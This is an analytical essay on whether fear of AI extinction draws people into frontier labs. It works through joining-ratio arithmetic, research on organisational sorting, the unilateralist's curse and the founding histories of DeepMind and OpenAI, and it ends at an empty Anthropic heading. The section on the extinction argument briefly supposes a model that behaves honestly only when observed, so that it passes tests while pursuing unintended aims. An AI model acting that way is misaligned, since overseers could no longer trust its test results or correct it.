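# Does concern about AI risk self-select people into building frontier AI?

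## Frontier AI labs and the people who fear what they build

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the people who build these models believe the technology could kill everyone, and in 2026 they say so in public, but most of them keep building it. Several founders voiced the same fear before they started their labs, so the fear may be part of what brings people into the work.

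Concern about AI risk inside the labs drew wide public attention on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill us all by the end of the decade. The replies from people who were staying are more puzzling than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within ten years, and added that the company has no plan yet for controlling systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported all three statements a few days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders there issued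 their own warnings.

The worry appears at all three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine alarming posts from the same week, with sour commentary. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no figure for the risk of extinction but described the pace of progress as terrifying. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Because Zeteo picked out alarming posts, the collection does not show how common the belief is.

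This fear is not new. In May 2023, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The amount of money involved has grown since then. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described the offering as the largest public stock offering ever. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, the company warned buyers that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

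*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) voices the obvious reply from outsiders: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Critics who ask this tend to suspect either hypocrisy or marketing. Those who suspect marketing think that talk of doom makes the product sound powerful, raises the company's valuation and invites regulation that only incumbents can afford to follow.

The theory probably explains some of what executives say, but it explains less of what researchers say. Coxon denied that the fear was a stunt and claimed that senior people tone it down for the press and admit to more of it in private. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that he would give up all his equity for a one per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would feel the same once the share sale had made that equity worth billions, which is a fair question because the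 post didn't commit him to giving anything up.

Anthropic's prospectus is less clear evidence than the headlines about it suggest. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the filing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. But American law requires companies to disclose what might hurt their investors, and the 93 pages also cover routine matters such as regulation and the loss of key staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a commentator who takes the danger seriously, finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down. That counts against the view that Anthropic sells itself on fear, although cautious lawyers would have written much the same text.

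### How many labs, and how many people

The cost of computing keeps the number of frontier labs small. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that Anthropic had committed to spending $637 billion on computing, including payments to SpaceX that could reach $3.1 billion a month. Few companies can raise money on that scale. Beyond the leading three, Meta, SpaceX and some Chinese firms such as DeepSeek train models at or not far behind the frontier. How many of them count as frontier labs depends on how large a gap one allows, but even a generous count comes to around ten labs in total.

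The frontier AI labs employ few people for their size in the economy. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough minimum for its headcount. Fried gives yearly revenue of $6.6 million per employee. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, so the two quarters together brought in about $28.4 billion. Dividing that by $6.6 million gives roughly 4,300 people, and including revenue from the other half of the year would raise the estimate somewhat. Google does not report DeepMind's headcount separately in its results. A reasonable guess is that the three labs together employ between 10,000 and 20,000 people.

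Many of those people don't work on training models. OpenAI meant to put most of its new hires into product development, engineering, research and sales, and a salesperson's view of extinction risk has little effect on what the company builds next. The researchers and the executives who direct them, whose beliefs might matter most, are a much smaller group than the whole staff. A few hundred people who join for the same reason could make up a noticeable share of that group.

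### The argument that AI could kill everyone

The people quoted above use "AI risk" to mean the chance that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its own future. Someone is concerned about AI risk if they think that chance is real enough to worry about. Many people have narrower worries about AI, such as lost jobs, deepfakes, cyberattacks or data centres' electricity use, and can have all of them without expecting a catastrophe on this scale.

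The argument starts from the labs' goal of building systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including science, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. If such a system worked against human interests, people might be unable to stop it, so its aims matter a great deal. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims in line by line. A model can score well while tending towards something nobody intended. This is hard to check, because a model that behaved honestly only under observation would pass the same tests as an honest one. Researchers call the task of getting the aims right alignment, and *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025) reports that some of them think the turn to machine learning has made it harder. A lab that waited until it knew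 how to do this would risk losing customers, staff and influence to rivals that pressed on, so each lab has a reason to build the next system before anyone can vouch for it. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, there may also be less time to find mistakes.

People who accept this argument differ widely in how confident they are in it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon with anything like present methods "would be a death sentence". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. This difference matters for where people choose to work. Someone who agrees with Soares has almost no reason to help a lab build superhuman AI, while someone who puts the risk at 10% can believe that careful people at a careful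 company might reduce it to 5%.

The argument can also fail at any of its steps. Highly capable systems might remain tools, with no lasting aims of their own. Training might produce aims that are imperfect but good enough. Engineers might find faults while the systems are still weak enough to correct. Even a very clever system would need factories, money and human cooperation before it could overpower anyone. No experiment can settle the matter yet, because such a system does not exist. VandeHei and Allen, who urge readers to take the insiders seriously, concede that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

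Competition is the step with the most direct evidence. According to Ortutay, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Mowshowitz's reading is that the company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that researchers who spoke to NPR complained that the leading labs in general concentrate on the race while safety falls behind. This competition explains how a company can sincerely describe a danger and still speed up, though the evidence does not prove that the race ends in disaster.

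### Capabilities research and safety research

Work inside a lab falls roughly into two kinds. Capabilities research makes models able to do more, while safety research is meant to keep them under control and behaving as their makers intend. Coxon did capabilities research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the long opening stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Hubinger and Marks do safety research. Marks specialises in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise a model on tasks too difficult for a person to check unaided. The warnings of September 2026 therefore came from both kinds of researcher, so concern about AI risk is not confined to the labs' safety teams.

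The division is simple but hard to apply. The standard example of this difficulty is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017. People pick the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Engineers then adjust the first model so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings.

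Training on human feedback makes good sense as safety research because it can train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful without being rude or dangerous. It also makes a far better product. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question, but after training on human feedback it answers. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, and much of what the public took for a leap in intelligence was an improvement in following instructions.

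Customers who want a model to follow instructions and safety researchers who want it to stay within bounds are asking for the same thing, up to a point. But a model can be pleasant and reliable on every task that people can check and still be unsafe on the ones they can't, and customers won't notice the difference until it matters. A larger pretraining run is clearly capabilities research, and a test of whether a model lies to its overseers is mostly safety research, but many other projects are both. A job title is therefore a poor guide to how someone affects the pace of AI. A person who joins a lab purely out of fear and works only on safety may still produce something the company can sell.

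### The AI safety community and effective altruism

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, writers, funders and organisations whose main aim is to reduce AI risk. Some work at the labs, and some want the labs shut down. Kaste visited Berkeley, where Soares's institute is one of a cluster of groups near the university campus, a short drive from the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hubinger belongs to the community as much as Soares does. They agree that the danger is real and that nobody has a solution, but they have drawn opposite conclusions about where to work.

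Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, overlaps with that community but is distinct from it. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford, and its early causes included cheap, well-tested ways of saving lives in poor countries. Many members later put AI risk near the top of their list because they reasoned that extinction would destroy every future generation along with the present one, so even a small reduction in its likelihood could outweigh almost any other good deed. Many effective altruists still work on malaria or farm animals, and many AI safety researchers dismiss the movement. It matters to the labs because its members tend to treat career choice as a moral problem with a best answer. Someone who thinks that way and believes AI is the greatest danger in the world is likely to ask which job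 would do most about it, and frontier labs are among the places hiring.

### Three questions

That is a plausible way for fear of AI to lead to a job at a frontier lab. The first question is whether people who are concerned about AI risk join these labs at a higher rate than similar people who are not. The presence of worried staff does not settle this, because they may have become worried on the job. VandeHei and Allen describe a typical Anthropic employee who watches models improve all day and spends nights and weekends discussing cures for cancer and the end of the world with others who do the same. A few years of that could frighten someone who arrived with no opinion. The evidence that might distinguish the two explanations includes founders' accounts and a petition that lab staff signed in July 2026.

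If concern about AI risk does lead people to join frontier labs, it changes which research the field does and who pays for it. It also affects how many knowledgeable critics remain outside the labs, with no salary or shares at stake.

Worried people at the labs may slow AI down or speed it up. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and acting responsibly can conflict with developing advanced AI. Frightened staff might hold back a dangerous model that a less worried company would have released, but if they are talented engineers, their work might also bring that model into existence a year early.

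## What self-selection means and what can be mistaken for it

People self-select into a group when those with some trait choose to enter it at a different rate from those without it. Here the trait is concern about AI risk. A count of worried staff can't show self-selection by itself, because it leaves out the worried people who went elsewhere. A lab can also end up with many worried staff for reasons that have little to do with who wanted to join.

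### The joining ratio

The joining ratio is the share of worried people who join a frontier lab divided by the share of comparable unworried people who do. A ratio of 1 means the two groups are equally likely to join. A ratio of 3 means worried people are three times as likely to join, and a ratio below 1 means they are less likely to.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 researchers could do the work of a frontier lab and 10,000 of them are worried about AI risk. The labs hire 2,000 of the 100,000, including 600 who are worried. So 6% of the worried researchers join, compared with about 1.6% of the others (1,400 of 90,000). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a joining ratio of about 3.9.

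That would be strong sorting, even though 94% of the worried researchers in the example never join a lab and 70% of the people who do join aren't worried. An outsider could say that worried people are more likely than others to join labs, a member of the AI safety community could say that hardly any of their friends work at one, and both could be right.

The joining ratio depends on when people became worried. Suppose 300 of the 600 became worried only after working at a lab for a while. Then only 9,700 researchers were worried when they chose their jobs, and 300 of them joined, or 3.1%. The other 1,700 recruits came from 90,300 unworried researchers, or 1.9%. The ratio drops to about 1.6, although 30% of lab staff would say they were worried in a survey in either case.

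It also depends on the comparison group. If *s* is the worried share of recruits and *b* is the worried share of everyone qualified to join, then

joining ratio = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

With *s* at 30% and *b* at 10%, this gives the example's ratio of 3.9. If 20% of qualified researchers were worried instead, the ratio would be 1.7, and at 30% it would be 1. A staff survey can estimate *s*, but *b* depends on who counts as a comparable person. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, compared 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations and found that personalities were similar within organisations and within occupations. Lab staff might likewise share a belief because of their occupation rather than their employer. The fair comparison is with machine-learning researchers who work elsewhere, because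 a comparison with the general public would mix the effect of the occupation with that of the lab.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model to explain how workplaces fill up with similar people. People apply to organisations where they expect to fit in (attraction), organisations hire the applicants who suit them (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Over years, this cycle makes an organisation's members more and more alike.

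Only attraction is self-selection into a lab. Selection here means hiring that favours worried applicants, and attrition means selective exit, in which people with a trait leave at a different rate from the rest. Socialisation, in which working somewhere changes people's beliefs, can produce the same similarity among staff even if no particular view made people keener to join, easier to hire or slower to leave.

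Early tests found that people in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities, but could not show which process had made them similar. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, examined about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personality differed significantly between organisations. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) found less variety of personality among employees with longer tenure, but this may have been because misfits left or because everyone grew more similar over time.

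When researchers tested the steps separately, the results were weaker. *Do People Make the Place?* describes an experiment on attraction in which each subject received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. Subjects who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in no other need measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* re-examined older data on attrition among managers, professionals and technical staff, and found no relationship between similarity of personality and leaving.

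*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018), by the management scholar In-Sue Oh and four colleagues, tracked all three steps over time. It found that selection contributed most to the similarity of people within an organisation, while attraction contributed most to the differences between organisations. If the same held for AI labs, self-selection might explain why one lab has more worried staff than another, but much of the agreement inside each lab would result from its hiring decisions.

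*The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025), a German study, is the best model for a study of AI labs. It used a panel survey that returned to the same people every year and measured their personalities in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. It separated people who joined an occupation from those who stayed in one and those who left, to test each process on the group it should affect. It found all the processes: people with similar personalities joined similar occupations, people who differed from their colleagues were more likely to leave, and people who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike.

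The effects were tiny, though. The study measured the difference between two people's personalities on a scale from 0 to 90 points. Two people who both stayed in an occupation between 2005 and 2009 had started an average of 22.85 points apart, compared with 22.90 for a stayer and a leaver. Differences in personality, age and gender together explained about 0.3% of the variation in how far apart joiners' new occupations were.

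None of this research measured beliefs about AI. A view about human extinction is more specific than a trait such as extraversion and probably easier to change, and some labs discuss extinction risk openly when they recruit. Both sorting and socialisation could therefore be much stronger for this belief than for personality. The German study's method can be applied to the labs, but its effect sizes are a poor guide to what we would find there.

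### Changes of mind, departures and hiring

To apply that method to frontier labs, researchers would ask people about AI risk before they join and again a year or two later, and would also follow similar people who took jobs elsewhere. If lab staff were no more worried than the others at the start but became more worried later, socialisation would be the explanation. Researchers could more easily use dated writing instead. If someone wrote a blog post about extinction five years before joining a lab, the lab was not the source of their worry, but most engineers never wrote such a post.

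Socialisation could easily happen at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), an excerpt from a Washington Post report, describes how the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the staff through essays, long internal memos and talks to the whole company twice a month. This probably changes some employees' minds, though not necessarily towards fear. A recruit who arrives frightened may find the daily work reassuring, or may find it uncomfortable to fear something that pays so well. If such recruits become less worried, a survey of current staff would understate how many came because they were worried.

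Departures can make the joining ratio look higher or lower than it was. Suppose worry has no effect on joining, so 200 of the 2,000 recruits are worried, the same 10% as in the whole pool. If half of the unworried recruits later leave and all the worried ones stay, 200 of the remaining 1,100 are worried. Anyone who treated those 1,100 as the original recruits would calculate a joining ratio of 2. Now suppose the true ratio is 3.9, but half of the 600 worried recruits resign in protest and everyone else stays. The apparent ratio falls to 1.9. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in protest, which slightly lowered the share of worried people on the staff. To correct for departures, a researcher needs the beliefs of everyone who joined in a given year, including those who have since left.

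Hiring is harder to separate from self-selection, because nobody joins a lab without an offer. Suppose 10% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others apply, which makes 1,000 worried applicants and 9,000 others. If the labs hire 600 of the worried applicants and 1,400 of the others, the joining ratio is again 3.9, but the whole difference comes from hiring, since worried researchers were no more likely to apply. The Fox School of Business (2018) noted in its account of Oh's research that companies tend to hire applicants who resemble their current staff, other things being equal. A lab that calls safety its mission has a further reason to do so.

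Anthropic's early hiring is consistent with both self-selection and selection by the lab. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of its first employees came from the AI safety community. That community is a small part of the AI field, so its members must have joined at a much higher rate than other people in the field. But the founders belonged to the same circles, and a new company tends to recruit people its founders know. Records of applications, offers and refusals would show how much of the difference arose before the lab made any choice, though some cases would remain unclear, such as a researcher who never applied but said yes when a recruiter called. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its latest recruits may not resemble its first ones in this respect.

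### Shared causes and professed worry

A worried person may also join a lab because of something that tends to go along with worry, rather than the worry itself. This is most likely a belief that AI will soon be very powerful, which makes the danger seem close and the work seem important, exciting and well paid. Someone who expects AI to stay unimpressive for fifty years has little reason to fear it or work on it.

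Such a belief could by itself produce a high joining ratio, even if worry had no effect on who joins. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 researchers expect powerful AI soon, and 6% of them join a lab, compared with 1% of the other 80,000. That again makes 2,000 recruits. Suppose also that 40% of those who expect powerful AI soon are worried, compared with 2.5% of the rest, which makes 10,000 worried researchers in all. Within each group, worried and unworried people join at the same rate. Yet 500 of the 10,000 worried researchers join, or 5%, compared with 1,500 of the 90,000 others, or 1.7%, so the joining ratio is 3.

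Long before the present boom, AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, compared predictions of when AI would match human abilities in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. People who worked on general AI typically expected this about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts suggests that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, but acknowledges that the specialists may just have known more.

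The same doubt applies to a recent survey of Anthropic's staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff may have joined because they already expected powerful AI soon, or they may have come to expect it by using the company's models every day.

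To test for a shared cause, a survey would have to ask about expectations and worry separately, then compare worried and unworried people who expect equally rapid progress. An experiment would be more convincing. A university could offer a course on AI risk to a random half of the students who wanted it, give the others a course on AI progress, and compare where the two groups went to work after graduating.

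Whether a shared cause should count as self-selection depends on what one wants to know. Under the definition above it does, because worried people enter at a higher rate and by their own choice. That definition is enough for learning what kind of people run the labs. But to learn whether warning people about AI leads more of them to build it, one must also know whether the worry itself causes them to enter. In the example with the shared cause it does not, so a campaign that frightened thousands of researchers without changing how soon they expected powerful AI would lead none of them to join the labs.

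Lastly, people may claim to be worried because they gain from it. Critics mostly accuse founders of this, but applicants also have a motive if a lab is known to like worried candidates. If 200 of the 600 worried recruits in the original example were pretending, the true joining ratio would be about 2.3.

Anonymous surveys are one way to check whether stated concern is sincere, because people who feign worry to impress an employer gain nothing by doing so anonymously. Another is to look at what people said before they had anything to gain by sounding worried. Turning down shares or a promotion is good evidence of sincerity, but not making such sacrifices is little evidence of insincerity, since sincere people may also want money. People can also hide their worry to protect their reputations. If Coxon is right that senior lab staff tone down their fears in public, their public statements understate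 how worried they are.

### The most hopeful of the worried

A high joining ratio would not show which worried people join. The labs probably attract the ones most hopeful about what a careful lab can do, and probability theory shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead a well-meaning group.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value separately, with some error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one member overrates it enough. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have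 done the same and hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that founding another frontier lab is truly harmful, with a value of −1, and that ten worried people are each able to found one. Their errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. To see the lab as beneficial, a person has to overrate it by more than 1, which happens with a probability of about 0.16. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

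*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *p* is the chance for each person. For ten people this comes to 1 − 0.84^10, or about 0.82. Even four people would have about an even chance of producing a founder.

Things go wrong in this model because the most favourable estimate decides the outcome. None of the ten is greedy or reckless, and they have no shared bias towards building. The people who act estimate the lab's value at about +0.5 on average, when its true value is −1. An interviewer who spoke only to founders would meet sincere, worried people who believed their lab was doing good, whether or not it was.

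Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people pool their information, mark down their own estimates to allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic of the group, or defer to a collective decision. In the example, a majority vote among the ten would approve the harmful lab only about once in 500 times. But the result depends on who votes. Some people can't found a lab because they decided long ago that building advanced AI was a bad idea and never learned how, and leaving them out would bias the vote towards approval.

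Founders can fairly object that the model assumes the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. Someone who starts a lab out of fear usually believes that others will build advanced AI anyway, and that it matters a great deal whether careful people are among them. If that is right, ten possible founders face ten different choices, because the value of starting a lab depends on who starts it. But this objection depends on each founder's estimate of their own carefulness, and people often overrate themselves.

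The assumption that people err independently is also doubtful. Worried people read the same essays and talk to one another, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. If all ten made exactly the same mistake, the chance of a harmful lab would fall back to 0.16, although they would then all found one together. Self-interest, which the model leaves out, would raise the chance. Founding a lab can make a person rich and famous, which makes a favourable estimate easier to reach.

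A more general objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. They answer that such successes may be more memorable than failures. The argument shows that the founders' sincere belief in their project is weak evidence that the project is good. It can't show that founding a frontier lab is harmful, because it assumes this from the start.

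The curse is milder for ordinary employees, because a lab doesn't depend on any one of them as it does on a founder, but hopefulness still affects who joins. If only the 6% of worried researchers with the most favourable view of working at a lab joined, their average view would be about two standard deviations above the average for all worried researchers. Pay, location and luck also affect who joins, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, if surveyed, worried staff should be more likely than worried people outside to say that frontier labs do more good than harm.

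### Hard cases

Some people worried about AI risk join a lab only to work on its safety team. Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes the new job as helping to design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Carlsmith was already thinking about AI risk when he chose the job, so this is a case of self-selection into a frontier lab. It is less clearly a case of worry leading someone to build AI, because a model's character affects both how safe it is and how many people want to use it.

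One way to deal with such cases is to calculate a separate ratio for each kind of work. Suppose that 450 of the 600 worried recruits join safety teams and 150 do capabilities research, while 50 of the 1,400 others join safety teams and 1,350 do capabilities research. The joining ratio is still 3.9 for the labs as a whole, but it is 81 for safety teams and exactly 1 for capabilities research, since 1.5% of each group goes into it. Worry would then lead people to join safety teams but have no effect on who makes the models more powerful, and a single ratio for all lab staff would hide this difference.

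Other worried people join for the pay. They count towards the joining ratio, which measures what people believe and where they go but not why. Pay also attracts unworried people, which limits the distortion. If the 10,000 worried researchers had joined at the same rate as everyone else, about 156 of them would have gone to a lab, so only the other 444 who joined need a special explanation. Pay would distort the result if worried people cared about it more or less than others do, or if the labs paid more for the skills that worried people happen to have.

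People may also have motives other than money that are unrelated to preventing a catastrophe. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution (openparliament.ca). They may consider human extinction as likely as worried people do, but welcome it. A survey that asked only how likely extinction is would not distinguish the two groups, so it should also ask whether respondents would object to it.

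An unusual case is a person who joins a lab in order to report on it. Worry led this person to apply, so the case meets even the strictest definition of self-selection. The effect on AI is hard to predict, because an informant has to do the job well enough to keep it, and at a frontier lab that may mean months of useful capabilities research. Daniel Ellsberg had access to the Pentagon Papers before he decided to leak them, so he is not quite a precedent. An employee who becomes alarmed after joining and then speaks out resembles him more closely, and belongs under socialisation. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from outside, since anyone who planned from the start to report on a lab would have had to hide the plan when interviewing.

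## Founders who started AI labs because AI worried them

Founders are better evidence than employees of whether worry about AI comes before work on it, because no employer picked them and some wrote about the danger before they had a company to promote. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed fear of AI early on, always alongside other motives. Other people with the same fear refused to build AI or told the founders not to.

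### DeepMind, 2010

Shane Legg started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Two years earlier he had finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. He also won a C$10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In a written interview in 2011, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. If people built it badly, he put the chance of human extinction within about a year of its arrival at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the number one risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

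The interviewer also asked whether people should learn how to make AI safe before building it. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can make a thing safe without knowing what it is or how it will work. That is a good reason to build and study small experimental systems, but a weaker reason to start a company that aims to build the full system. Legg himself warned that once companies and governments took the danger seriously, they might panic in secret and start an arms race.

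The interview took place after the founding, so it can't prove that worry was the motive. The Council on Foreign Relations' description of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, lists the "sweetness of discovery" among the reasons scientists pursue AI, along with money and power. Discovery would have been enough reason for someone with Legg's thesis topic to pursue AI.

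Some of DeepMind's first money came through people who worried about AI. Legg and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, which Thiel helped fund. But Thiel backed them partly because he liked bets that other investors scorned, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's work. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, who had helped create Skype, was clearly afraid of AI. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) reports that he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out, and that he had no doubt such machines were coming soon.

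Legg continued to warn people about AI as the company grew. He told TIME in 2023 that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon human-level AI might arrive and what it might do, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. If those conversations took place before she accepted the job, she is hard to count in the joining ratio, because she was already worried when she joined but her worry came from the lab.

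### OpenAI, 2015

Sam Altman's worry is the best documented, and he published it before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine could wipe people out without hating them, by using up resources they need to live while pursuing some unrelated goal.

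His remedy at the time was regulation. In a second post, he asked governments to monitor the companies working on superhuman AI, require safeguards and pay for safety research. He did not propose a new lab in either post. He thanked several people for reading drafts of the second, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic.

By May, Altman had changed his proposed remedy. He told Elon Musk in an email that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would own the technology and the staff would earn start-up-like rewards if it worked. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released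 through the lawsuit between the two men and by OpenAI itself.

In the email, Altman went from fearing AI to proposing a lab by assuming that AI was coming whatever he did and that his group would handle it better than Google. He had little evidence for the first assumption, because nobody had yet tried to stop AI or even to regulate it. In June he told Musk that he would hold back a planned public letter about regulation until the lab was under way. Still, one investor's letter would hardly have stopped Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014.

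Altman also saw a business opportunity. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports on a public interview that June in which he joked that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In the same interview, he said that if he were president he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

Musk's fear centred on Google and Hassabis. At the trial in 2026, he testified that he had once asked Larry Page, a founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) quotes Musk's account of Page's reply, that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". This is Musk's account of a private conversation, given in a lawsuit he wanted to win, but it fits his emails from the period. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress"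 and that if it won, one mind would rule the world.

OpenAI's founders feared both that one owner would monopolize AI and that nobody would be able to control it. These fears call for opposite remedies. A second lab prevents a monopoly if owners can control their AI, but if nobody can, it adds another chance of disaster. The founders' first public plan, to spread the technology as widely as possible, addressed only the fear of monopoly.

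Six days after OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised the lab's openness with a parable about a cheap atomic bomb that tends to explode on the workbench if its maker gets anything wrong. World leaders, pleased that no country can monopolise the bomb, send instructions to every household, and within a week everyone is dead. An unnamed correspondent sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the lab would share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and that in the meantime sharing everything helped with recruitment. His reply addressed the complaint about openness but not whether another lab should exist.

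### What Musk v. Altman brought out

Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million, lost a struggle for control and left in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). He sued in 2024, claiming that his co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the lab's charitable purpose. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether the founders had abandoned their mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

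In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.) But they told Musk that his own terms would let him become a dictator too. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the hope of financial return had been driving their own decisions.

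That same month, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted that line when she sent the case to trial, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance group, asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this and answered, "It's power," according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

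The notes and emails of 2017 show that money and control mattered a great deal by then, but they are weaker evidence about 2015. Between those years, according to OpenAI's own published timeline, the founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing, which gave them a reason to fight over ownership. The first recruits had been offered much less than they could earn elsewhere. Facebook's AI group had verbally offered one founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 each, then added $100,000 the day after the launch, when DeepMind was trying to hire them away. They also got a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. People who turned down that much money cared about something besides money, though it may have been the colleagues or the promise to publish research rather than fear of extinction.

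### Anthropic, 2021

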